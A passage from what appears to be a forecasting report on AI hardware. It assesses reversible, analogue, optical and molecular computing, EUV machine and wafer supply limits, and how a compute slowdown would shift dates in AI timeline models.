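With RC at 1 picosecond and a ramp of 100 picoseconds, the heat is 1 percent of CV² instead of 50 percent. Each tenfold slowing of the ramp cuts the heat by another factor of ten, until leakage during the longer ramp cancels the saving.

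To discharge the wire just as gently, the circuit needs a separate record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1, which can be either the inputs or another copy of the result. Charles Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) how to keep such records without filling up the memory. The machine computes the answer while saving its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the intermediate results. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires extra memory. The power supply must also recover the returned charge with very little loss, which requires a high-quality electrical resonator.

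At today's prices, running reversible chips slowly costs more than it saves, as it does for chips run at very low supply voltages. If reversible chips ran at a tenth of the speed, the owner would need ten times as many to do the same work, and the electricity saved would be worth only about a tenth of the price of the original set. Reversible logic would become attractive only if chips became much cheaper relative to power, or if heat were the only thing preventing manufacturers from stacking many layers of logic.

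In the late 1990s, an MIT group built Pendulum, a small processor whose instructions could all run backwards. Ayala, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) described a 4-bit superconducting processor in *MANA*. It has over 20,000 switching elements and charges and discharges gently, but doesn't preserve all its information. They estimated that the technology was about 80 times as efficient as "7 nm" silicon, including the refrigeration needed to keep it near absolute zero. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip with an on-chip resonator and saved less than half the energy. Reversible circuits pass the device test and a modest circuit test, but none has come close to the thousandfold savings that theory allows.

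### Analogue and optical chips

Neural networks tolerate small errors, so a chip could do their arithmetic approximately, using physical quantities such as voltage and current. In a typical analogue chip, a grid of wires has an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Voltages represent the input numbers, and the resistors' conductances represent the parameters. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add where they meet. The grid therefore multiplies a whole table of parameters by the input in one step, without moving the parameters from memory.

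*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider family of such chips. Engineers normally spend energy and time making components predictable, one-directional and synchronised. Physics-based chips drop some of these requirements, and can multiply with a handful of components instead of tens or hundreds of transistors. Several of the researchers work for Normal Computing, which develops such chips, but they propose a fair test. A physics-based chip should beat the best digital chip in both running time and energy on the same algorithm, since designers can usually trade one for the other.

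Arithmetic takes about 64 percent of the running time in the language models studied in *Defying Moore*, so even instant multiplication would make them only 2.8 times as fast. Removing the memory traffic as well would raise the limit to 10 times.

IBM's 2023 analogue speech-recognition chip stored parameters in 35 million memory cells and performed 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That figure is between Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit ratings, and Rubin's accuracy guarantees are much better. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest programmable analogue chips hold fewer than 10⁸ parameters. A model with 10¹² parameters would need over 10,000 of them, and the chips would have to exchange data constantly. The cells are also hard to rewrite accurately and they wear out, which is a serious drawback for training because training changes every parameter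 many times.

Optical chips multiply by altering the brightness or phase of light. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an optical processor that ran standard neural networks and reached 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule at roughly 16-bit accuracy, compared with 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Much of the energy goes into converting numbers between electronic and optical form. Optical links between chips, which TSMC already plans to produce, are much more likely to succeed than optical arithmetic.

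Wright and colleagues propose giving up programmability and building one trained model into the hardware. In their optical example, a block of patterned glass would store one parameter in each cube one wavelength wide. At a wavelength of 1 micrometre, a cubic centimetre would hold 10¹² parameters, but no one has built such a block. The start-up Taalas has hard-wired a language model with 8 billion parameters into a chip made of ordinary digital transistors. The chip runs the model about ten times as fast as a GPU on a tenth of the power. Fixed hardware can make a finished model cheaper to run, but it can't train a new one, so it doesn't belong in a forecast of training compute.

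### Molecular manufacturing

The most ambitious proposal would replace the factory as well as the transistor. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build products by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. His *Nanosystems* (1992) analyzed the physics of such machines and of a computer they might make.

Drexler's computer is mechanical. Its signals are the positions of diamond-like rods a few atoms wide, with knobs along their sides. When an input rod slides forward, its knob moves into the path of another rod and blocks it. Whether the second rod can move thus depends on the first, just as a transistor's current depends on its gate. Drexler calculated that each logic gate would occupy about 10 cubic nanometres and switch in 0.1 nanoseconds. A processor with a million of these interlocks would fit in a cube 400 nm wide,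 and at 1 GHz it would use about 60 nanowatts. Per interlock and cycle, that is

> 60 × 10⁻⁹ W ÷ (10⁹ per second × 10⁶) = 6 × 10⁻²³ J

or about half a million times less than one switch of a present-day transistor. It is also a fiftieth of Landauer's limit, which is possible because most of the steps are reversible.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon-60, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need more manipulators than could fit in so small a space ("fat fingers"). He added that atoms would stick to the manipulators ("sticky fingers"). Drexler and several colleagues replied that a machine need only position the reacting molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. In a 2003 exchange, Smalley said that enzymes work in water and can't build materials such as diamond. Drexler answered that the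 proposed machines would work in a vacuum, with rigid arms and conveyors in place of floating molecules.

Smalley did not show that the idea is impossible, since Drexler's design never required a separate finger for each atom. The larger gap is that Drexler did not show how to build the first machine. The physicist Richard Jones added in *Soft Machines* (2004) that constant thermal motion and strong surface forces suit the flexible parts found in cells better than rigid gears. Stiff diamond parts might still work under these conditions, but only experiments can settle the question. A National Research Council review concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing.

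Experiments have confirmed the basic principle of building by positioning single atoms and molecules. In 1999, Lee and Ho used the tip of a scanning microscope to bond carbon monoxide molecules to single iron atoms. Sugimoto and colleagues (2008) wrote "Si" on a surface at room temperature by swapping twelve atoms in an hour and a half, or 7.5 minutes per atom. At that speed, one tip would need 160,000 years to build Drexler's 400 nm processor, which would contain about 10¹⁰ atoms if it were solid diamond. Huff and colleagues (2018) made a working OR gate from individual silicon atoms, but it was electronic and lay flat on a surface. Drexler's mechanical logic has not yet passed even the device test.

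### From laboratory to factory

| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1986, NTT | 2019 | 33 |
| Fin transistor | 1989, Hitachi | 2011 | 22 |
| Nanosheet transistor | 2003, Samsung | 2022 | 19 |

The length of the wait for a product depends heavily on the starting date. It was 13 years from the University of California, Berkeley's fin transistors of 1998, but only five from IBM's 2017 nanosheets, which closely resembled the eventual product. The longer waits apply to a technology that has just produced its first device, and the shorter ones apply once researchers have a version that fits an existing factory.

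These examples are biased towards success, because technologies that fail never get a production date. They also kept silicon as the channel and reused most of the existing factory. For new materials, Trakarnvanich and colleagues note that gallium nitride and silicon carbide took roughly two decades to go from first devices to a kit that outside designers could use. Those materials went into power electronics, where a few large transistors are enough.

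Even volume production doesn't guarantee success. In 2015 Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a memory that kept its data without power and was much faster than flash. It went on sale in 2017, so it had passed the first four tests. But it cost more than flash and was slower than DRAM, and both of those kept improving. Without large sales, its cost could not fall. Micron abandoned it in 2021, and Intel did the same in 2022, writing off $559 million.

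### Odds for the 2030s

The first single-layer MoS₂ transistor with good performance dates from 2011, 28 years before the end of 2039. Two of the three waits in the table were shorter than 28 years. If atom-thin channels have a one-in-four chance of ever entering mainstream logic, their chance of doing so by the end of 2039 is about 17 percent (¼ × ⅔). The one-in-four figure is a judgement based on the remaining problems with yield and contacts and on TSMC's interest.

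History suggests slightly lower odds. In about six decades, no material other than silicon's own alloys has displaced silicon as the main channel material in mainstream processors. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success after n failures as 1/(n + 2). Counting each decade as one failure gives 12.5 percent per decade. Twelve percent is a reasonable figure for atom-thin channels, the leading candidate.

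The estimates below are for volume use in AI processors by the end of 2039. They do not yet account for AI speeding up chip development, and those after the first row are rougher.

| Technology | Furthest stage so far | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Atom-thin channels | Small circuits, first 300 mm wafers | 12% |
| Carbon nanotubes | Small circuits, factory trials | 4% |
| Analogue or optical arithmetic for training | Working chips no better than GPUs | 4% |
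| Reversible logic | Small circuits with modest savings | 2% |
| Molecular manufacturing | Single atoms placed by hand | Under 0.5% |

There is about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the five technologies succeeds. The chance that any of them raises price-performance tenfold above the trend by 2039 is much smaller, perhaps 2 percent, because the most likely candidate offers the smallest gain. A 12 percent chance that atom-thin channels double density would raise the average forecast by 12 percent, and AI chips now improve that much in under four months. A forecaster can leave all five out of forecasts for the years before 2035, because a factory process that started in 2033 would take about two more years to affect a trained model.

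Trakarnvanich and colleagues list milestones that would justify raising the odds for atom-thin channels. One is a wafer with 10,000 working transistors, gates shorter than 100 nm, a yield above 95 percent and threshold voltages that vary by less than 50 millivolts. Another is a processor that runs above 10 MHz on less than 2 volts. The most important is a design kit from a foundry, because foundries release one only when they expect customers. If a major foundry releases a kit for atom-thin logic by 2030, the 12 percent estimate should at least double. If none of the milestones has been met by the early 2030s, the estimate should fall below 5 percent.

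## Counting the machines and factories that make chips

No replacement for silicon is likely to affect AI training before about 2035, and silicon itself is improving slowly. If a square millimetre of chip stops getting faster, developers can get more computation only by using more chips, so the number that factories can make becomes the limit. The computing speed added each year is

> new AI compute = performance per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of that area used for AI

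This formula gives the total computing power available to all developers, while the budget formula gives what one developer can afford. The total matters more when chips are scarce. Better transistors and designs raise performance per area. The area produced depends on factories and their machines, and the share used for AI can rise only to 100 percent.

### The machines behind a gigawatt

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated a limit on AI from the number of these machines. He counts AI chips by the electricity their data centres draw. A gigawatt (GW) of Rubin systems costs about $50 billion and, by Nvidia's ratings, performs 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

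Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin takes 55,000 wafers at "3 nm", 6,000 at "5 nm" and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Each "3 nm" wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time manages

> 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

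Producing a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Chip makers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to deliver 70 that year, 80 the next and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. At 3.5 machines per GW of yearly output, that many could make 200 GW of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts all the AI data centres in the world at about 30 GW at the start of 2026.

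The machines are a tiny part of the cost. Three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion and can print a gigawatt of chips every year. If they last ten years, they account for $120 million of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt, or 0.24 percent. Chip makers could pay several times as much for the machines without making AI chips much more expensive. ASML's production rate limits the supply.

### Varying the inputs

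Without rounding, Patel's inputs give 207 GW a year. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Patel's value | Alternative | GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 700 | 600, leaving out those delivered during 2030 | 177 |
| Machines | 700 | 860, if ASML's output grows 30% a year | 254 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 108, if all machines improve as much as ASML's newest | 297 |
| Uptime | 90% | 80% | 184 |
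| "3 nm" wafers per GW | 55,000 | 27,500 | 285 |
| EUV exposures for memory | About 0.8 million per GW | Twice as many | About 145 |
| Share used for AI | 100% | 50% | 103 |
| Share used for AI | 100% | 30% | 62 |

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is probably closer to the real average than the 230 at which ASML (2026) rates its current machine. ASML expects ratings of 260 around 2028 and 330 in 2031, but ratings are peak speeds. Machines run slower on difficult layers, which need stronger doses of light, and many of the machines in use are older and slower. The existing machines could make 150 to 180 million exposures a year at 75 wafers an hour, and at least 450 million at 230. Epoch AI estimates that factories made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in the "3 nm" to "5 nm" range for the chips of 2025, which would need at most 70 million exposures. Memory and other processes are unlikely to need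 the remaining 380 million that the machines could make at 230 wafers an hour.

Patel's count of 55,000 wafers is harder to judge. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest printable size, enough for 30 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia's ratings imply about 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt, and their dies would fill only 13,000 wafers if none were defective. Defects, central processors and network switches raise the number, but Patel's count is about four times the 13,000.

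Production figures suggest that most of this gap is real. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 "3 nm" wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). That is about 2 million a year. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI uses just under 60 percent of them. AI's share would supply 21 to 23 GW a year at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, or about 90 GW at 13,000, which is far more than expected. In Europe 2031, AI capacity grows about 2.2-fold a year, which implies 36 GW of additions in 2026, though some of these are older chips that don't use "3 nm" wafers. The true requirement is therefore probably between 50 and 100 percent of Patel's figure.

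The share of machines that serve AI matters most. *The Binding Constraint* (2026), by the energy-data company Enverus, estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of EUV exposures in 2025 and will use about 30 percent by 2030. With Patel's other inputs, 30 percent would be enough for 62 GW a year. Enverus forecasts only 25 GW, with a range of 18 to 35. That looks too low unless Enverus counts only the chips' power and not the whole data centre's, because the "3 nm" factories alone can already supply nearly 25 GW.

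Europe 2031 assumes a 50 percent share and calculates that EUV machines could supply 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031. It forecasts that about 370 GW will be installed by 2031. These are six-year totals, whereas Patel's 200 GW is for a single year, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

Patel sells data on the chip industry and declined to give some figures in the interview because customers pay for them. Talk of shortages helps that business. Chiam and colleagues work for the same firm, so their agreement with Patel is not independent confirmation. Still, the calculation is simple enough that a forecaster who distrusts an input can replace it.

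### ASML's plans

ASML has already raised its plans beyond what Patel expected. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and would increase that by 30 percent in 2027. It was also studying another 30 percent increase for 2028. These increases would bring annual output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel had expected little more than 100 a year by the end of the decade.

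Three months later, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quoted chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that even the planned supply "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" in either year. ASML is looking for ways to expand capacity by more than 30 percent in 2028, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

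The statement supports Patel's view that lithography machines will be scarce, but it is weaker evidence of how long the scarcity will last. Buyers often order more than they need during a shortage and cancel later, and suppliers have reasons to advertise that they are sold out. But ASML had received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 by July (ASML, 2026). According to Euronext's *ASML raises 2026 forecast*, ASML's expansion plans also allow for Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is building in Texas.

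If ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, chip makers will have 730 to 780 by the end of the decade. If its output keeps growing 30 percent a year, they will have 840 to 890. Growing from about 275 machines to Patel's 700 would require an increase of about 20 percent a year, and reaching 860 would require 26 percent. Faster machines could add up to 7 percent a year if older ones received similar upgrades. The area term in the identity can therefore grow by roughly 20 to 35 percent a year until 2030, as long as the number of EUV exposures per wafer doesn't rise.

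Much faster growth would be difficult. Patel points out that an EUV machine's light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves its mask comes from Connecticut, and its optics come mainly from the German company Zeiss. Each machine has about 18 mirrors and related parts, and a small number of specialists make them to extreme precision. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it on several planes and rebuilds it at the customer's factory over many months. Patel also blamed suppliers' caution, because companies at each step down the chain were preparing for a little less demand than their customers predicted. ASML's announcements since then suggest that this caution is fading, while the shortage of specialists will take longer to fix.

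Chip makers can also raise the output of their existing machines with upgrades from ASML, many of which are now software and cause little interruption. ASML's customers report that one exposure on a High-NA machine can replace three ordinary ones. Intel already uses High-NA machines for some of the chips it sells.

### AI's growing share of the wafers

AI chip production has recently grown much faster than 35 percent a year because AI chips now use wafers that previously went to other products. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins processors to HBM, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers.

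Epoch AI estimated the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price, then scaling up for other manufacturers. It estimated the designers' use of wafers from chip sales, die sizes and the fraction of dies that work. It also allowed for the roughly 16 weeks between making the logic and shipping the finished chip. Companies publish few of these numbers, so the 12 percent figure is uncertain, but errors in the assumptions can't explain a gap as large as the one between 12 and 90 percent.

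Packaging and memory, rather than logic wafers, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. AI could have used eight times as many advanced wafers before running out. TSMC responded by expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025.

That room has been disappearing in 2026, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon move their main AI chips to "3 nm" at the same time. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of TSMC's "3 nm" wafers to rise from just under 60 percent this year to 86 percent in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12 percent, because they cover a single process and include central processors and network chips. They do show that growth from taking a larger share of "3 nm" wafers is nearly over, since going from 86 to 100 percent would add only a sixth to the supply. AI chips can still replace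 phone chips on "2 nm" wafers, but that growth will also end.

TSMC has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where its machines stand, so it can't simply install more of them. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. Patel thinks EUV machines will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, once new factory buildings are ready.

Enverus still called packaging the main near-term bottleneck in June, but Chiam and colleagues had said in March that it was easing. They note that other companies can do some of the packaging, and that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can use. Their account better fits the 2026 shortage of "3 nm" wafers.

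Memory remains scarce. A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4. Manufacturers used to earn more from HBM, but the price of ordinary DRAM has risen so much that they now have little reason to switch production to HBM. A quarter of the "3 nm" wafers meant for phones could make 700,000 Rubin GPUs if there were enough memory for them. A forecast should estimate the limits from logic, memory and packaging for each year and use the lowest, because applying all three as successive discounts would understate the supply.

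### How long expansion takes

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho estimated how the time between planning an AI project and deploying the result grows with the size of the investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
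| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Overall, lead time rises by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. When Edelman and Ho wrote, OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing equipment, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

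Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 67, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the lead time would increase by only 1.8 years. The other three years or so of delay come from assuming that investors will fund the growth in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns before they pay for the next. If they commit to several stages at once, the delay will be much closer to two years than to five.

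So far, Edelman and Ho's assumption that investors would be patient fits chip manufacturers better than the companies that buy the chips. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned $600 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to the interview with Patel. Part of it pays for power equipment and construction that they will not use until 2027 or later. Chip manufacturers waited longer to spend. The boom in AI data centres began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not exceed its previous peak until 2025, and the cleanroom shortage followed.

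Edelman and Ho recognise that lead times might lengthen by only a few months per tenfold increase, and that a determined government could shorten them. They also expect the effect to reach a company's total computing capacity before its largest training runs, because the company can devote more of its chips to training for a year or two.

Patel's figure of two to three years for a new factory covers only construction. Edelman and Ho also count permits and the time to reach full production. A factory that a company decides to build at the end of 2026 would reach full production in about 2031. Through 2028, then, the supply of chips depends mostly on buildings and machines that companies have already ordered.

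### Could a plateau make chips cheaper?

If manufacturing processes stopped advancing, factories would remain competitive for longer. Suppose buildings and machines make up half the cost of a wafer when the owner spreads their price over five years. Spreading it over ten years would cut the wafer's cost by a quarter. TSMC could also use new machines to add capacity instead of equipping factories for the next process. Rivals such as Samsung and Intel would have time to catch up and compete on price. A seller with a gross margin of 70 percent charges 3.3 times its costs. If competition reduced that margin to 50 percent, the seller would charge twice its costs, and the price would fall by 40 percent.

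Chips would also stay useful longer. Patel calculates that owning and running an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years. If $1.00 of that pays for the hardware, keeping the chip for eight years would reduce the total to about $1.03. Some AI companies have recently agreed to rent H100s that were already about two years old for another two or three years, at up to $2.40 an hour. That price reflects the chip shortage and the greater value of newer AI models rather than a plateau, but it shows that AI chips can hold their value well beyond two years.

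Keeping chips in use longer adds less to the world's total computing capacity when production is growing. If yearly production is constant, keeping chips for eight years instead of five increases the number in use by 60 percent. If production grows 30 percent a year, the increase is only 20 percent, because most chips in use are new.

Older factories could also help. ASML reports that customers are adding capacity at "5 nm" and "4 nm" as well as "3 nm". Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips at "7 nm" too, which manufacturers can do without EUV, and guessed that this might add 50 to 100 GW. That seems too high. With 150,000 wafers a month and half as much computation per wafer, "7 nm" factories would add the equivalent of about 16 GW a year on Patel's figures. The chips would also still need HBM.

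Patel objected that older chips fall further behind in practice than their rated speeds suggest, because the links between them are slow. For example, he said that in some cases Blackwell can generate text about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. But he noted that both generations use essentially the same manufacturing process. The example is therefore better evidence that designers can keep improving chips during a plateau than it is that "7 nm" factories are useless, since designers could apply some of the same improvements to a new "7 nm" chip.

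For now, though, prices are rising. TechNode reports that TSMC plans to charge up to 15 percent more for "3 nm" wafers in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* reports that ASML will raise its prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028. Memory prices have roughly tripled in a year, according to Patel. As long as customers compete for every wafer, manufacturers can keep any savings from longer-lived factories as profit.

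Once supply catches up, the three savings calculated above (cheaper wafers, lower margins and longer-lived chips) would together cut the cost of computation to about a third (0.75 × 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.33). The actual reduction would be smaller, because wafers are only part of a chip's cost. At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year, price-performance triples in less than three years, so the one-time savings from a plateau could replace less than three years of progress.

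## Converting a hardware path into a date for advanced AI

A price-performance path shows how much computation a budget will buy each year. To get a date from it, a forecaster must also estimate how much computation advanced AI requires, or how fast AI systems improve as computation grows. Older timeline models rely on the first estimate and newer ones mostly on the second. How far a hardware slowdown moves the date depends heavily on which timeline model the forecaster uses.

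### Cotra's forecast in hindsight

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast took the chance of transformative AI by a given year to be the chance that the effective compute a developer could afford by then would exceed the computation needed to train it. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the training requirement from the human brain. The median date was 2050.

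Spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each grew exponentially at first and then levelled off. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra had price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, or 32 percent a year, and levelling off after six orders of magnitude by 2100. That was half as many orders of magnitude as the previous 60 years had brought. Cotra also listed where a 144-fold gain over the first 20 years or so might come from:

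| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs suited to deep learning | 6 |
| Manufacturers spreading research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Larger volumes, specialisation and optimisation | 2 |

Better transistors account for only a factor of 3. The last three rows account for a factor of 8, mostly because chips get cheaper once their designs stop changing quickly. The factor of 8 looks high, since cheaper wafers, lower margins and longer-lived chips would together cut the cost of computation to a third at best.

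Cotra called the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of the model, but it has held up better than the forecast for algorithms. At 49 percent a year, price-performance would have risen 11-fold between 2020 and 2026, about twice the 5.3-fold rise at Cotra's rate. For algorithms, Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, a 4- to 8-fold gain over the same period. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a gain of about 3.5× a year, which compounds to 1,800-fold in six years.

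Later models of this type gave earlier dates. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the effect of AI automating AI research and originally gave 2040. With updated figures for compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's 2023 model had a median of 2029 but gave a 10% chance of a date after 2084, because spending and algorithmic progress could both reach a limit before AI was good enough.

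In Epoch AI's model, chips also last longer when progress slows. The model sets a GPU's useful life at 1.2/(g + 0.1) years, where g is the yearly growth in chip speed. A chip lasts three years at 30 percent growth and twelve years with no growth, so a plateau would quadruple the computation that each chip performs over its life. This fourfold increase overstates the benefit to a single training run, because the developer must still buy all the chips at the start.

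### Dates from measured progress

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, estimates the requirement from AI's measured progress rather than from the brain. It originally measured that progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An agent has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent itself takes. Its 80 percent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, and is always shorter. From 2019 to 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months.

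The model first relates time horizon to effective compute. It then extrapolates that relationship to an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Finally, it simulates how fast effective compute will grow. Software improves through research, which needs coding, computation for experiments and good judgement about which experiments to run. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of this work.

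*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) shows how much the assumptions about compute matter. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the new model put a slightly stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder", in December 2031. The group's previous model had given January 2027. The five-year difference breaks down as follows:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
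|---|---|
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Counting the computation that experiments need | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years later |
| Other updated settings | About 1 year later |

Lifland's notes, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (May 2025), indicate how large a slowdown the group had in mind. Lifland expected training compute to grow 4.5× a year until 2027, then to slow to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031, which is 3.4 times slower on a log scale. Lifland wrote the notes for an update of the older model, so the newer model may use somewhat different figures.

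A slowdown that large moves the date by only about a year, partly because most of the progress happens before the slowdown takes full effect. The delay is larger for later dates. When a user of the model changed one setting so that the Automated Coder arrived around 2040, the time from then to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers attributed most of the difference to compute growing more slowly by then. The AI Futures Project has said that this slower growth spreads the late dates further apart.

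Other assumptions matter more for the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, which put the Automated Coder in 2029. With doublings at a constant pace, the date was 2034, or 2030 if that pace was one doubling every four months, as seen in recent models.

The group's dates have since moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The compute inputs had not changed since December, although Brendan Halstead had come to expect more investment. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought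 that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

### When capability follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues reach a much larger effect from a compute slowdown, using a simpler model. Let Y be the time horizon, C the computation used for training, E the computation used for experiments and A the efficiency of algorithms. The time horizon depends on effective compute through some function F:

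> Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, but each improvement may make the next harder to find:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experiments grow at a steady rate, this ratio settles at a constant value, which requires A^β to grow exactly as fast as E^λ. With growth measured on a log scale,

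> growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Suppose a 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's computation, then

> growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

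The researchers tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since models in the same family have nearly the same algorithms. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line when both are on log scales. After the researchers adjusted for differences in level between models and benchmarks, one shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points.

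The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, so the largest one had too little for its size. When the team replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same training loss, the fit rose to 95 percent. Whitfill and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families. The test also covers only the half of the theory about how the time horizon depends on training compute, not whether algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments.

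The team's forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending. In the forecast, growth continues at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Past trend continues | Compute slows |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | | 7 years later than the trend |

The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because that milestone comes later on any path, so more of the remaining progress happens after spending slows. The delays would shrink if AI keeps improving faster than the seven-month trend, because more of the progress would happen before the slowdown.

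These delays come entirely from spending. The forecast assumes that price-performance will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a plateau in chip progress would lengthen the delays beyond four and seven years.

The model leaves out any speed-up from AI doing the research. In it, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. The team states that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster on the same hardware. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little if their number grows at a similar rate to compute.

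METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against the assumption. METR guessed that AI contributed about 80 percent of the acceleration on a log scale, which is a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8). The proportional rule is therefore better for estimating the longest delay a compute slowdown could cause than for estimating a central date.

### A sudden tenfold cut

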